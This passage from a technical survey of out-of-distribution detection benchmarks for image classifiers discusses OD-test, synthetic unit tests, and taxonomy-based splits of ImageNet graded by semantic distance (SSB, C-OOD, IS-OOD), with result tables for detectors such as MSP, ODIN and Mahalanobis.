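
Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a scheme called OD-test that uses three datasets instead of two:

1. Train the underlying model on the known dataset.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings using held-back known images and a second dataset of unknowns.
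3. Measure accuracy on new known images and a third dataset, which played no part in the first two steps.

They repeated this for all compatible combinations of seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, and averaged the results. Each method went through 308 such experiments. Known and unknown images had equal weight, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

An ordinary binary classifier trained to tell the known dataset from the second one was nearly perfect when tested on those two datasets, but its accuracy fell to 68% on a third. It had learned what distinguishes the first two datasets, which helped little with other data. This is an extreme case, because a whole network can adapt far more than a detector with one threshold. The other methods also did worse with a third dataset, and in general the two-dataset test overstated accuracy more for methods that could adapt more to the second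 dataset.

ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy there was below 80%. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with the nearest training image beat a threshold on MSP on average across all the experiments. It did well on small images such as handwritten digits, but its accuracy fell towards chance on larger ones. Like the pixel model's result on CIFAR-10, this suggests that some of the usual datasets are very easy tests for a detector.

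OD-test fixes the tuning problem but not the one that Ahmed and Courville raised. The third dataset is still a different collection with its own resolution and style, so a detector can pass by responding to those. OD-test also can't stop the field from slowly adapting to the same few benchmarks as researchers keep the methods that score well on them. *ClusterMine* raises the concern that this has already begun.

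Training on examples of unknowns carries a further risk that the usual table of AUROCs on unrelated datasets doesn't show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to be uncertain about a collection of outlier images. This improved detection on most of the OOD datasets tested, including SVHN and Textures, but made the network worse at recognising known classes under covariate shift.

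### Why keep the far tests?

Unrelated images are still a useful test. Classifiers do receive irrelevant images, and cameras do fail or get covered. A detector that can't handle these inputs has a real fault, however well it detects unfamiliar dog breeds.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, the paper that introduced NINCO, tested this with 17 sets of synthetic images that they call unit tests, after the small automatic checks that programmers run on their code. Some are entirely black, white or a single shade of grey. Others have coloured stripes, random noise or smooth blobs. Each set has 400 images, and a detector fails if its FPR@95 is above 10%. (The same paper also checks popular OOD datasets for contamination, the subject of a later section.)

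Many detectors failed, including some of the best on natural photographs. The table gives the FPR@95 (lower is better) of three detectors on two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and a convolutional network called ConvNeXt.

| Network and detector | NINCO photographs | Black | White | Grey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, MSP | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ViT, ViM | 32.6% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
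| ViT, Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, MSP | 47.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ViM | 41.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, Mahalanobis | 49.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On ConvNeXt, ViM is better than MSP on photographs of unknown classes, but it accepts every black image as a known object. Such failures can be oddly specific, since the same detector accepts only 0.5% of images in a random single colour. Mahalanobis on the ViT has the lowest error of any combination in the study and passes all 17 unit tests, but on ConvNeXt it fails on all three plain colours. ViM and Mahalanobis each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of the study's 26 networks.

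Testing only on close classes would have missed this problem. It is also easy to fix, since a check on the pixel values would catch a black frame without a neural network. A crude pixel model like Ahmed and Courville's could be useful for this, even though it is nearly useless for finding new classes.

Failing a far test is therefore more informative than passing one, which is only weak evidence that a detector works. If a detector accepts black frames, or cars in the case of Shah's apple-leaf classifier, it has made a mistake however the task is defined and whichever features it used. If it rejects them, it may be responding to the new class or only to the colours and resolution.

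Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed unit tests separately rather than including them in the average over natural images. An FPR@95 of 20% on single-colour images could be a serious fault in a system with a camera, but it would hardly show in an average over dozens of harder classes.

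## How is a test set cut from different depths of a taxonomy?

Testing whether a detector can flag an unfamiliar kind of bird, and not just black frames or photographs of cars, requires unknown classes from the same source as the known ones and a way to tell how close each unknown class is to them. If the classes belong to a taxonomy, researchers can get both by removing whole branches before training.

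### Cutting branches off a small tree

Suppose a dataset has six classes, arranged like this:

- animal
  - dog: dalmatian, Great Pyrenees
  - bird: junco, robin
- artifact: ball, car

Animal and artifact join at the root of the tree. The six classes are its leaves, and a node together with everything below it is a subtree. To build a test, a researcher picks a node, removes its subtree from the training data, trains a classifier on the remaining classes and uses photographs of the removed classes as the unknowns.

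| Subtree removed | Unknown classes | Classes left for training | Links from junco to the nearest of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| junco | junco | dalmatian, Great Pyrenees, robin, ball, car | 2 (robin) |
| bird | junco, robin | dalmatian, Great Pyrenees, ball, car | 4 (either dog) |
| animal | dalmatian, Great Pyrenees, junco, robin | ball, car | 5 (ball or car) |

A photograph of a junco, a small North American bird, is an unknown in all three tests. In the first, the classifier was trained on the junco's sibling, the robin, and could easily mistake one for the other. In the second, it was trained on two other animals but no birds. In the third, it was trained only on balls and cars. So removing a small subtree deep in the tree gives close unknowns, while removing a large one near the root gives distant unknowns, because it also takes the junco's nearest relatives out of the training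 set.

Comparing the three tests directly would be a little unfair, because the classifiers have five, four and two classes, and MSP tends to get worse as the number of classes grows. It is better to make several cuts at once and train a single classifier. If we remove both junco and the dog subtree, the classifier learns robin, ball and car. The junco is then a close unknown, two links from the robin, and the dalmatian is a more distant one, four links away.

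This example also leaves "bird" with only one class below it. If robins are the only birds in the training data, a classifier can't learn how robins differ from birds in general. To avoid this, *ProHOC* (2025), which introduces a method for placing unknown images in a class hierarchy, deletes any node that has only one child after the cut and attaches that child to the deleted node's parent.

### The same procedure on ImageNet

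Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, made such cuts in ImageNet-1K. The paper is mainly about a classifier that can answer "bird" when it sees an unfamiliar bird, but testing it required unknowns at several distances. Their procedure, which dates from a first version in 2022, had five steps:

1. **Prune the tree.** Starting from the WordNet hierarchy, Linderman and colleagues removed every node with a single child, since it separates nothing. The resulting tree had 369 internal nodes above the 1,000 classes and was 15 levels deep.
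2. **Choose subtrees.** They picked nodes at random in three bands of depth. Subtrees starting at levels 3 to 6 gave the coarse unknowns, levels 7 to 10 the medium ones and levels 11 to 15 the fine ones.
3. **Remove the classes.** The cuts took out 229 classes, which left 771 for training.
4. **Train from scratch.** They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, for 90 passes through the remaining images. They repeated this with three random seeds.
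5. **Score each group separately.** Each detector got one AUROC for the fine unknowns, one for the medium and one for the coarse.

All three groups face the same classifier and the same known images, so differences between the AUROCs come from the unknowns.

The 2022 version lists 74 coarse, 101 medium and 54 fine classes, but the coarse and fine counts are probably swapped, so anyone rebuilding this test should check them. Every ImageNet class has 50 test images, so the overall AUROC should equal the average of the three groups, weighted by their number of classes. With 54 coarse and 74 fine classes, this average is 77.96% for MSP, which matches the published overall figure. The printed counts give 78.50%. The swapped counts also match the published overall figures for the other two detectors below.

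### Results for fine, medium and coarse unknowns

These are the AUROCs for ImageNet-1K, averaged over the three training runs:

| Detector | Fine | Medium | Coarse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 74.3% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | 76.3% | 79.8% | 82.0% |
| MOS | 74.7% | 74.0% | 87.1% |

MSP and ODIN do better as the unknowns get more distant, though most of MSP's gain comes between fine and medium. MOS drops by 0.7 points from fine to medium, which is within the variation between training runs, and then rises by 13 points.

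The way MOS works may explain this. It divides the known classes into a few large groups and adds an "other" option to each. During training, images from the other groups serve as each group's examples of "other". At test time, MOS rejects an image if all the groups assign it to "other". An unknown that resembles none of the groups is easy to reject. But if an unknown animal falls within a group of known animals, MOS hasn't been trained to label it "other" in that group. Linderman and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the results.

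Even the coarse unknowns were not very easy to detect, perhaps because the cuts were small. Together they removed only 54 classes. ImageNet-1K has several hundred kinds of animal, so no cut was as drastic as removing all the animals from the toy tree.

Linderman and colleagues also ran the same detectors on the usual unrelated datasets, which were not always easier to detect than the coarse ImageNet classes. MSP's AUROC was 88.2% on iNaturalist but only 80% to 81% on SUN, Places and Textures, about the same as on the coarse classes. ODIN did better on all four datasets than on the coarse classes, with AUROCs from 84.7% to 91.1%. MOS did worse on Textures than on the coarse classes (83.3%) and better on the other three datasets.

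### How far to trust depth

Depth in WordNet is only a rough measure of closeness. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry, 2020), which studied whether classifiers still recognise a broad category when its members change, found two problems with the hierarchy and edited it by hand before using it. WordNet groups things by meaning rather than appearance, so an umbrella and a roof are both "coverings" although they look nothing alike. It is also much more detailed in some places than in others, with a "dog" subtree 25 times as large as its "cat" subtree.

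Removing nodes with a single child doesn't solve either problem. Only branches with many subdivisions reach level 11, so Linderman's fine unknowns may come disproportionately from finely divided groups such as dogs. A class at level 5 with nothing below it would count as coarse even if it had a very similar sibling. Some of the gap between the fine and coarse results could therefore come from the kinds of object in each group rather than their distance from the known classes.

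The pattern also appears in other taxonomies. Fleischmann, Bennette and Inkawhich (2023), in *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection*, used a dataset of aircraft photographs labelled by manufacturer, family and variant. One of their splits removes every de Havilland aircraft, every variant of the Airbus A340, and a single variant of the Boeing 737, the 737-400. In a similar test they made from satellite images of ships, the known classes are specific types of military ship, the distant unknowns are mostly civilian ships, and the close unknowns are a catch-all class of other military ships. On both datasets, every method they tested did worse on the deepest cut than on the shallowest.

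An aircraft's manufacturer isn't a visual category either, and airliners from rival companies can look alike. Depth in these trees seems to predict how hard unknown classes are to detect on average, but it is a poor predictor for any particular class.

### Holding out one hound at a time

The simplest version of the design takes known and unknown classes from the same branch. Besides holding out CIFAR-10 classes, Ahmed and Courville proposed tests on five groups of closely related ImageNet classes. They had in mind applications such as wildlife monitoring, where a photograph of a new species should go to an expert instead of being labeled as a known one. They started from the 20 largest groups in the ImageNet hierarchy and inspected the images by hand. They left out beetles, for example, which had seemed ideal, because the labels "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" overlapped in some cases.

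Within each group, they again held out one class at a time, which is like training only on the birds in the toy tree and removing each species in turn. The table shows the average precision of MSP next to that of guessing:

| Group | Classes | Guessing | MSP | Accuracy on known classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hounds | 12 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 85.1% |
| Cars | 10 | 10.0% | 21.5% | 77.2% |
| Snakes | 9 | 11.1% | 18.6% | 69.7% |
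| Spiders | 6 | 16.7% | 21.2% | 68.4% |
| Fungi | 6 | 16.7% | 42.6% | 88.2% |

MSP beats guessing in every group, but only slightly for snakes and spiders. The classifiers for those two groups also make many mistakes on classes they have learned, because they were trained from scratch on so few images (about 1,300 per class). If a classifier is often unsure about known spiders, low confidence is a weak sign that a spider is unknown.

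Average precision varies widely between individual classes. In the fungus group, it is 52.4% for the stinkhorn and 25.4% for coral fungus. For the yellow garden spider, *Argiope aurantia*, it is 13.0%, which is worse than guessing. All of these unknown classes have siblings in the training data, so closeness in the taxonomy doesn't determine how hard a class is to detect. These tests include no distant unknowns, so they can't measure how a detector's performance changes with distance.

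### Aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) built larger tests from four existing datasets. They removed random classes from each dataset to serve as fine unknowns and took coarse unknowns from the other three datasets. A bird classifier, for example, had to reject both unfamiliar birds and photographs of cars. They made three random splits per dataset.

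They chose datasets with narrow classes because an earlier test had drawn an objection. That test treated CIFAR-100's leopards as close unknowns for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but CIFAR-10 has a "cat" class, and it is debatable whether a model that has learned "cat" should reject a leopard or recognise it as a kind of cat. If the known classes are individual bird species, an unfamiliar species is more clearly a new class.

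The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three splits, for MSP and for outlier exposure.

| Dataset | Known classes | Held-out classes | MSP, coarse | MSP, fine | Outlier exposure, coarse | Outlier exposure, fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 90 | 10 | 95.0% | 80.7% | 99.7% | 80.6% |
| Cars | 150 | 46 | 97.7% | 90.3% | 100.0% | 89.9% |
| Butterflies | 150 | 50 | 97.9% | 80.4% | 98.5% | 79.9% |
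| Birds | 200 | 55 | 93.4% | 77.1% | 99.5% | 77.0% |

Outlier exposure nearly solves the coarse tests but doesn't help with the fine ones. For birds, it reduces the FPR@95 on coarse unknowns from 31% to 2%, but the rate on unfamiliar birds stays at 78% to 79%. Reporting only the coarse results would make outlier exposure look like a large general improvement.

Zhang and colleagues propose mixing each outlier image with a known one and training the network to be less confident the more of the outlier the mixture contains. On the fine tests, the better of the method's two versions raised AUROC by 2.0 to 2.6 points over MSP, which is small compared with the gap between the fine and coarse tests.

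The coarse unknowns here, unlike Linderman's, come from different datasets, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the datasets. I doubt this explains most of the gap, because a car and a butterfly are also very different. Still, the design is less suitable for measuring the effect of distance alone.

### Plankton, bubbles and house numbers

A more recent benchmark divides its classes by what the system is for. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, started with 92 classes of images collected in Daya Bay, near Shenzhen in China:

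- The 54 ID classes are plankton that matter for routine monitoring, such as jellyfish, which can clog the cooling-water intake of a nuclear power plant.
- The 26 near-OOD classes are mostly other plankton, which are rarer or less important to monitor.
- The 12 far-OOD classes are mostly bubbles, particles and fragments of animals.

They also tested seven unrelated datasets, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as a second far-OOD group. The bubbles and particles are especially useful because they are distant in meaning from the known classes but come from the same sea images, and a deployed system will encounter them.

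The near group, however, covers several distances in the taxonomy. Two types of calanoid, a kind of small crustacean, are in the group while two others are among the known classes, which makes them siblings like the junco and the robin. The group also includes the larva of a bryozoan, which belongs to a phylum with no known class. The closest case is a type of cyclopoid, another small crustacean, which counts as known when it carries eggs and as unknown when it doesn't. A detector that accepts the one without eggs as known has arguably recognised the right animal.

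The AUROCs of three of the 22 detectors in the study show that the near group isn't always the hardest:

| Detector | Near-OOD plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 94.4% | 93.5% | 87.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.4% | 96.7% | 100.0% |
| ViM | 96.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |

Mahalanobis and ViM follow the expected order, but MSP does best on the near group, with an FPR@95 of 35%, and worst on the unrelated datasets of non-marine photographs, with 47%. The label "near" therefore describes a group's classes, and whether the group is harder for a given detector has to be measured.

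The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Han and colleagues trained nine kinds of network and reported each detector's result on the one where it did best, choosing separately for the near and far tests. MSP's near result, for example, comes from a different network than its two far results. Choosing a network by its score on the test unknowns also makes the figures somewhat optimistic, just as tuning a detector's settings on them does.

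### Gains and costs

The main advantage of cutting up one dataset is still that known and unknown images share a source, as Ahmed and Courville pointed out. Large cuts can weaken this advantage. For example, removing every kind of boat also removes most pictures of open water, so a detector might respond to the water instead of the boats.

When classes are removed from training, their training images can also be used for testing. *ProHOC* adds these images to the test set of its ImageNet benchmark, so it has many more images per unknown class than the 50 that ImageNet provides for testing.

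The most obvious drawback is that each new set of cuts requires retraining. Linderman's longest ImageNet-1K runs took about 52.5 hours on two GPUs, according to the 2022 version of the paper, so ten sets of cuts could take more than 1,000 GPU-hours for one training method. MSP and ODIN can share a network, but MOS needs its own. Ahmed and Courville's five groups are much smaller, but holding out each of the 43 classes in turn, with three runs each, still meant training 129 networks for the basic classifier alone.

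Using only one split saves money but can be misleading. On the three aircraft splits in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, MSP's fine AUROC was 85.9%, 78.7% and 77.6%. The order of the detectors also changed, with MSP beating ODIN by 3.2 points on the second split and ODIN beating MSP by 1.0 on the third. MSP's results for cars varied much less, from 90.2% to 90.6%, possibly because each split held out 46 classes instead of 10. But the butterfly splits held out 50 classes and still differed by more than five points.

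Linderman and colleagues trained three networks on a single set of cuts, so the small variation they report (about 0.2 points for MSP) reflects the random seed and not the choice of removed classes. I trust the broad pattern in their table more than a one-point difference between two detectors.

Pretraining can also expose a network to the classes held out for testing. Linderman and colleagues trained from scratch because the available ImageNet weights came from networks trained on the removed classes. The experiments in *Mixture Outlier Exposure* started from ImageNet weights, as is common for datasets with few images per class. Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds from their training outliers. But ImageNet-1K includes dozens of kinds of bird, so the network may already have learned to recognise some of the species meant to be unfamiliar.

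The removed species still count as OOD under the label-based definition. But the test then measures whether a detector can reject a class missing from the final classifier's list, not whether it can notice something the network has never seen. Removing every picture of a junco and retraining is usually impractical for models pretrained on huge collections of web images.

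## How can unknown classes be graded by distance without retraining?

Researchers can keep a published ImageNet-1K classifier and take the unknowns from the 20,000 or so other classes in ImageNet-21K, instead of removing classes from the training set. Those photographs come from the same collection process as the known ones, and one test can serve hundreds of existing models. The drawback is that researchers have to measure how far each outside class is from the known ones, whereas removing branches of the class taxonomy before training sets the distance by the depth of the cut. They can measure distance using the taxonomy, a classifier's mistakes, or the features that a network computes from the images.

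### Counting links in WordNet

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, used the taxonomy to build the ImageNet part of their Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). They started from a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes and counted the links in the taxonomy between each outside class and each of the 1,000 known ones. They sorted the outside classes by their total distance to the known classes, then took 1,000 distant classes as an "easy" set and 1,000 close ones as a "hard" set. SSB-hard in OpenOOD v1.5 is a version of this hard set.

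The small tree from the last section shows how such a count works. Suppose a classifier knows the dalmatian, Great Pyrenees, robin, ball and car, and we want to grade four outside classes, shown in italics:

- animal
  - dog: dalmatian, Great Pyrenees
  - bird: robin, *junco*
  - *cat*
- artifact: ball, car, *teapot*
- *mushroom*

| Outside class | Links to the nearest known class | Total links to all five known classes |
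| --- | --- | --- |
| junco | 2 (robin) | 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 |
| teapot | 2 (ball or car) | 2 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 19 |
| mushroom | 3 (ball or car) | 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18 |
| cat | 3 (either dog or the robin) | 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 17 |

The totals rank the junco as the most distant of the four, although it is the robin's sibling. It is at the bottom of a deep branch, many links away from everything else. The mushroom has no relative closer than the root and still gets a lower total. The real tree is much larger and the known classes are spread unevenly over it, so the distortion may be smaller there. But a total over 1,000 classes mostly reflects a class's position in the whole tree, rather than whether it has one close relative that a classifier could mistake it for.

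Using the nearest distance would fix this problem, but the links would still be unequal in size. The junco and the robin, both small birds, are two links apart. So are the teapot and the ball, which have little in common except that people made them. Unequal links also affect *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021), which counts a class as a possible near unknown if it descends from the parent of a known class. The plunger is a known class whose parent is "hand tool", so the can opener, another hand tool, counts as near. The lawn mower is also a known class, but it has no near unknowns because its parent, "garden tool", has no other descendants among the ImageNet-1K classes.

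SSB's grades predict difficulty on average. The table gives AUROCs for Max-Logit and ARPL, a method that trains the network to keep known classes away from learned points that represent "everything else".

| Known classes | Max-Logit, easy | Max-Logit, hard | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | 78.7% | 72.8% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| 100 bird species | 88.3% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
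| 50 aircraft variants | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 77.7% |

The gap on ImageNet is five to six points. Vaze and colleagues also tried random sets of outside classes, and increasing the number of classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points. The choice of classes therefore affects the result much more than their number.

For the birds, Vaze and colleagues used visual attributes. Every image in the dataset has labels for 312 of them, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They calculated how often each attribute appears in each species and compared the resulting lists of frequencies. An unknown species is hard if its list resembles that of a known one. These attributes are closer to a classifier's input than a position in WordNet is, and the gap between easy and hard is larger (nine points for Max-Logit), though the datasets differ in other ways too. But few datasets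 have such labels, and only the ImageNet test in SSB works with a published classifier, while the bird, car and aircraft tests require newly trained ones.

### Near, far and neither

The benchmark by Kim and colleagues also requires training, because its known classes are only 200 of the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. But its method of sorting the other 800 could be applied to ImageNet-21K with a published classifier. Kim and colleagues drew 200 near unknowns at random from the classes that share a parent node with a known class, and discarded the rest of that group. The remaining 394 ImageNet classes form an "external" set that is not used in testing. Detectors that need examples of unknowns can use this set for training or for choosing their settings, much like the second dataset in OD-test. The far unknowns come from collections of food, objects and scenes, from which they removed any class whose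 name matched an ImageNet class or one of its close relatives in WordNet.

MSP had an AUROC of 77.5% on the near classes, 80.7% on food, and about 83% on both objects and scenes. This is the expected order, but it doesn't hold for every detector. Energy, fine-tuned on the external classes, scored 77.9% on the near classes but only 63.5% on food.

WordNet distance can also determine which outside classes count as unknown. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) uses a published classifier trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, and takes its outside images from ImageNet. A scene classifier that labels an ImageNet photograph of an alp as "mountain" hasn't made a mistake that a user would care about. Recalcati and colleagues therefore counted the ImageNet classes most similar to a scene class as in-distribution.

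They averaged three measures of similarity. Path similarity is the inverse of the number of links between two concepts. The Leacock–Chodorow measure compares the number of links with the depth of the whole taxonomy. The Wu–Palmer measure accounts for the depth of the nearest common ancestor, which partly corrects for unequal links because two concepts that join near the bottom of the tree get a higher score than two that join near the root. Three cut-offs produced the test sets T40, T45 and T50, in which 56, 90 and 140 ImageNet classes are ID, respectively.

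| Unknown images | MSP | Max-Logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN house numbers | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, with only the shared classes removed | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, T40 | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| ImageNet, T45 | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet, T50 | 62.3% | 66.3% |

House numbers again make a much easier test. The small decline from T40 to T50 is surprising, because removing the most similar classes from the unknowns should make the test easier. It probably happens because those classes are now counted as known, and they add photographs of objects that a scene classifier is not confident about. So these three sets don't measure the effect of distance alone.

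They also leave out connections that are obvious to people. Most pictures of bedrooms contain a bed, but a bed is not a kind of bedroom, so a measure that follows only "is a kind of" links places the two far apart. Recalcati and colleagues charted the classifier's predictions and found many such pairs of objects and scenes. Land animals, for example, were often classified as "veterinarian office".

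### Measuring confusion

We can measure directly which classes look alike to a network. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) argued that the choice of unknowns is subjective, so a paper should report how similar the unknowns are to the known classes. They expect unknowns close to the known classes to be more common in practice. For example, a disease detection system will often encounter patients with an unusual combination of conditions, but rarely images from a completely broken sensor.

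Their measure is the confusion log probability (CLP). It requires an ensemble of extra classifiers, which learn the known and unknown classes together. For an image *x*, let *c*ₖ(*x*) be the probability of class *k*, averaged over the ensemble. The CLP of a set *D* of unknown images is

CLP(*D*) = log [ (1/|*D*|) Σₓ Σₖ *c*ₖ(*x*) ]

where *x* runs over the images in *D* and *k* runs over the known classes only. In other words, it is the logarithm of the average probability that the ensemble gives to the known classes when the right answer is an unknown one.

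Suppose three leopard images get total probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 on the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The average is 0.15, so the CLP is log 0.15, or about −1.9. If pictures of oranges average only 0.001, their CLP is about −6.9. A CLP closer to zero means that the unknown class is closer to the CIFAR-10 classes. Winkens and colleagues treated each CIFAR-100 class in turn as the unknown for a CIFAR-10 network and ordered the classes by CLP, which ranged from roughly −7 to −1. Leopards were at the near end because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees were at the far end. Their method adds a training task in which the network learns to tell individual images apart, and it helped most with the near classes.

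Unlike the classifier used for MSP, the CLP ensemble was trained with "leopard" as a possible answer, so any probability it gives to "cat" reflects a real resemblance and not just unfamiliarity. The ensemble has to be trained, even if the classifier under test stays as it is. CLP also doesn't separate semantic from covariate shift. If the unknown images are blurrier than the known ones, the ensemble can use the blur to tell them apart, and the classes will look more distant than they are.

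### Eleven levels for each model

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, graded unknown classes by the tested model's own confidence, without extra classifiers. They were responding to ImageNet-O, whose unknowns were chosen because they fooled one network, a ResNet-50 using MSP. Of the 525 models they tested, ResNet-50 did worst on ImageNet-O, so the dataset reflects that network's weaknesses more than it represents hard unknowns in general.

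Their framework, C-OOD (for class-out-of-distribution), builds a separate test for each combination of a model and a detection score:

1. **Filter the outside classes.** They removed the ImageNet-1K classes from ImageNet-21K, along with everything above or below them in WordNet. They also removed duplicates and classes that usually appear together with a known one, such as "pool table" and "pool ball".
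2. **Split the images.** Each remaining class contributes 200 images, with 150 for grading the class and 50 for testing.
3. **Grade the classes.** A class's severity is the average score that the detector gives to its 150 grading images. High confidence in an unknown class means that it is hard to detect.
4. **Form groups.** They sorted the classes by severity and slid a window of 1,000 classes along the list, one class at a time.
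5. **Pick eleven groups.** Level 0 is the easiest group, level 5 is the median and level 10 is the hardest, with the others at every tenth percentile in between.

Six outside classes with average scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 form five groups when the window is two classes wide. Level 0 contains the classes at 0.2 and 0.3, level 5 those at 0.35 and 0.5, and level 10 those at 0.6 and 0.8.

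Every model's AUROC fell as the level rose, and was close to chance at level 10. This decline was expected, because the levels were defined by the scores that the AUROC depends on. The size of each model's decline and the composition of the levels are more informative. Across the models, most outside classes appeared in every level, so a class that is hard for one network can be easy for another. A few classes were hard for nearly all the models. For example, every model labelled more than half of the images of the viceroy butterfly as monarchs, a closely similar butterfly that is an ImageNet-1K class.

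Each model is tested on its own set of unknown classes, so level-5 scores can't show which of two models would do better on the same images. Suppose model A has an AUROC of 85% on its level-5 classes and model B has 80% on its own. If B scored 90% on A's classes and A scored 75% on B's, B would be better on both groups despite its lower level-5 score. The level-5 score measures how well a model detects unknowns that are moderately difficult for that model, which may be useful to someone who has already chosen it.

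Galil and colleagues argue that models can be compared at the easiest and hardest levels, 0 and 10. Suppose model A scores 60% on its own hardest classes and model B scores 55% on its own. No group is harder for A than its own level 10, so A must score at least 60% on B's hardest classes, where B scores only 55%. A similar argument works for level 0, but neither covers the levels in between.

Even this argument is only approximate. The framework grades classes by average confidence, but AUROC depends on ranking, so the group with the highest average confidence doesn't always have the lowest AUROC. If every known image scores 0.9, a class with two images at 0.85 has a higher average than a class with images at 0.6 and 0.95. But the detector separates the first class perfectly, while for the second it ranks only half of the pairs of known and unknown images correctly.

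Comparing two detectors on the same network has the same difficulty, because Galil and colleagues re-sorted the classes for each score. Testing ODIN on MSP's groups could have given ODIN an unfair advantage, since those groups contain the classes where MSP does badly. On their best network, a Vision Transformer, ODIN improved on MSP by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10. The argument about extremes suggests that the 9% gain is real, at least on the classes that are hardest for MSP.

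They also tested CLIP, a model trained on image–caption pairs that classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. Averaged over all levels, the best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models, but at level 10 it fell below the median. They suspect that the names partly cause this, since "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" share a word.

Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better than the same networks without this pretraining, especially at the easier levels. This finding needs more caution because the unknowns in the test are ImageNet-21K classes, which the pretraining may have included. Vaze and colleagues noted the same problem with a Vision Transformer that did unusually well on SSB.

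### An eight-by-eight grid

The methods described so far give each class one distance. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead grade individual images and measure semantic and covariate shift separately. They compare deciding whether an image is OOD to deciding how many grains of sand make a heap. For example, ImageNet-1K has a class for African elephants, and ImageNet-21K has one for African bush elephants. Their Incremental Shift OOD benchmark (IS-OOD) records this shift as small, without requiring a decision about whether the bush elephant is a new class.

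The measurements use CLIP, which turns both images and texts into lists of numbers, or features, in the same space. Long and colleagues wanted one half of the list to describe what an image shows and the other half to describe how it shows it. CLIP's features aren't arranged this way, so the researchers trained a rotation *W* to rearrange them. They used short texts for training because it is easy to change a text's subject or style while keeping the other fixed.

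For example, take "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a teapot". In the semantic half, the two dogs should be close together and the teapot far away. Training therefore reduces

dist(dog photo, dog sketch) − dist(dog photo, teapot photo) + α

where α is a fixed margin. For the covariate half the roles are reversed, so the two photos should be close and the sketch far away. Since CLIP places matching images and texts near each other, the same rotation should also work for images.

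A check on ImageNet-1K suggests that it mostly does. CLIP classified 70.1% of the images correctly using all of its features, 67.5% using only the semantic half, and 7.3% using only the covariate half. On the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, the semantic half was slightly more accurate than the full features (66.8% against 64.8%), as we would expect if it had lost information about style.

Long and colleagues then compared each ImageNet-21K image with the ImageNet-1K images. They defined an image's semantic shift as its distance to the nearest known image in the semantic half, and its covariate shift as the same distance in the other half, but they measured to the tenth-nearest image so that one odd neighbour couldn't decide the result. They divided each distance into eight levels, which sorts 11.6 million images into a grid of 64 cells. Only 898 images combine the largest semantic shift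 with the smallest covariate shift, and none combine the smallest semantic shift with the largest covariate shift.

They ran eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, using one cell at a time as the unknowns. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, for each additional level, and includes a second set of tests on generated images.

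| Detector | Photographs, semantic | Photographs, covariate | Generated, semantic | Generated, covariate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| ODIN | +5.3 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +0.7 |
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| DICE | +4.5 | −1.3 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
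| RankFeat | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 |

MSP gains 5.6 points per level, or about 39 points over the seven steps from level 1 to level 8. Mahalanobis gains only about 25 points. Part of the gain could come from contamination at the lowest levels, where some images may show known objects that a detector should accept.

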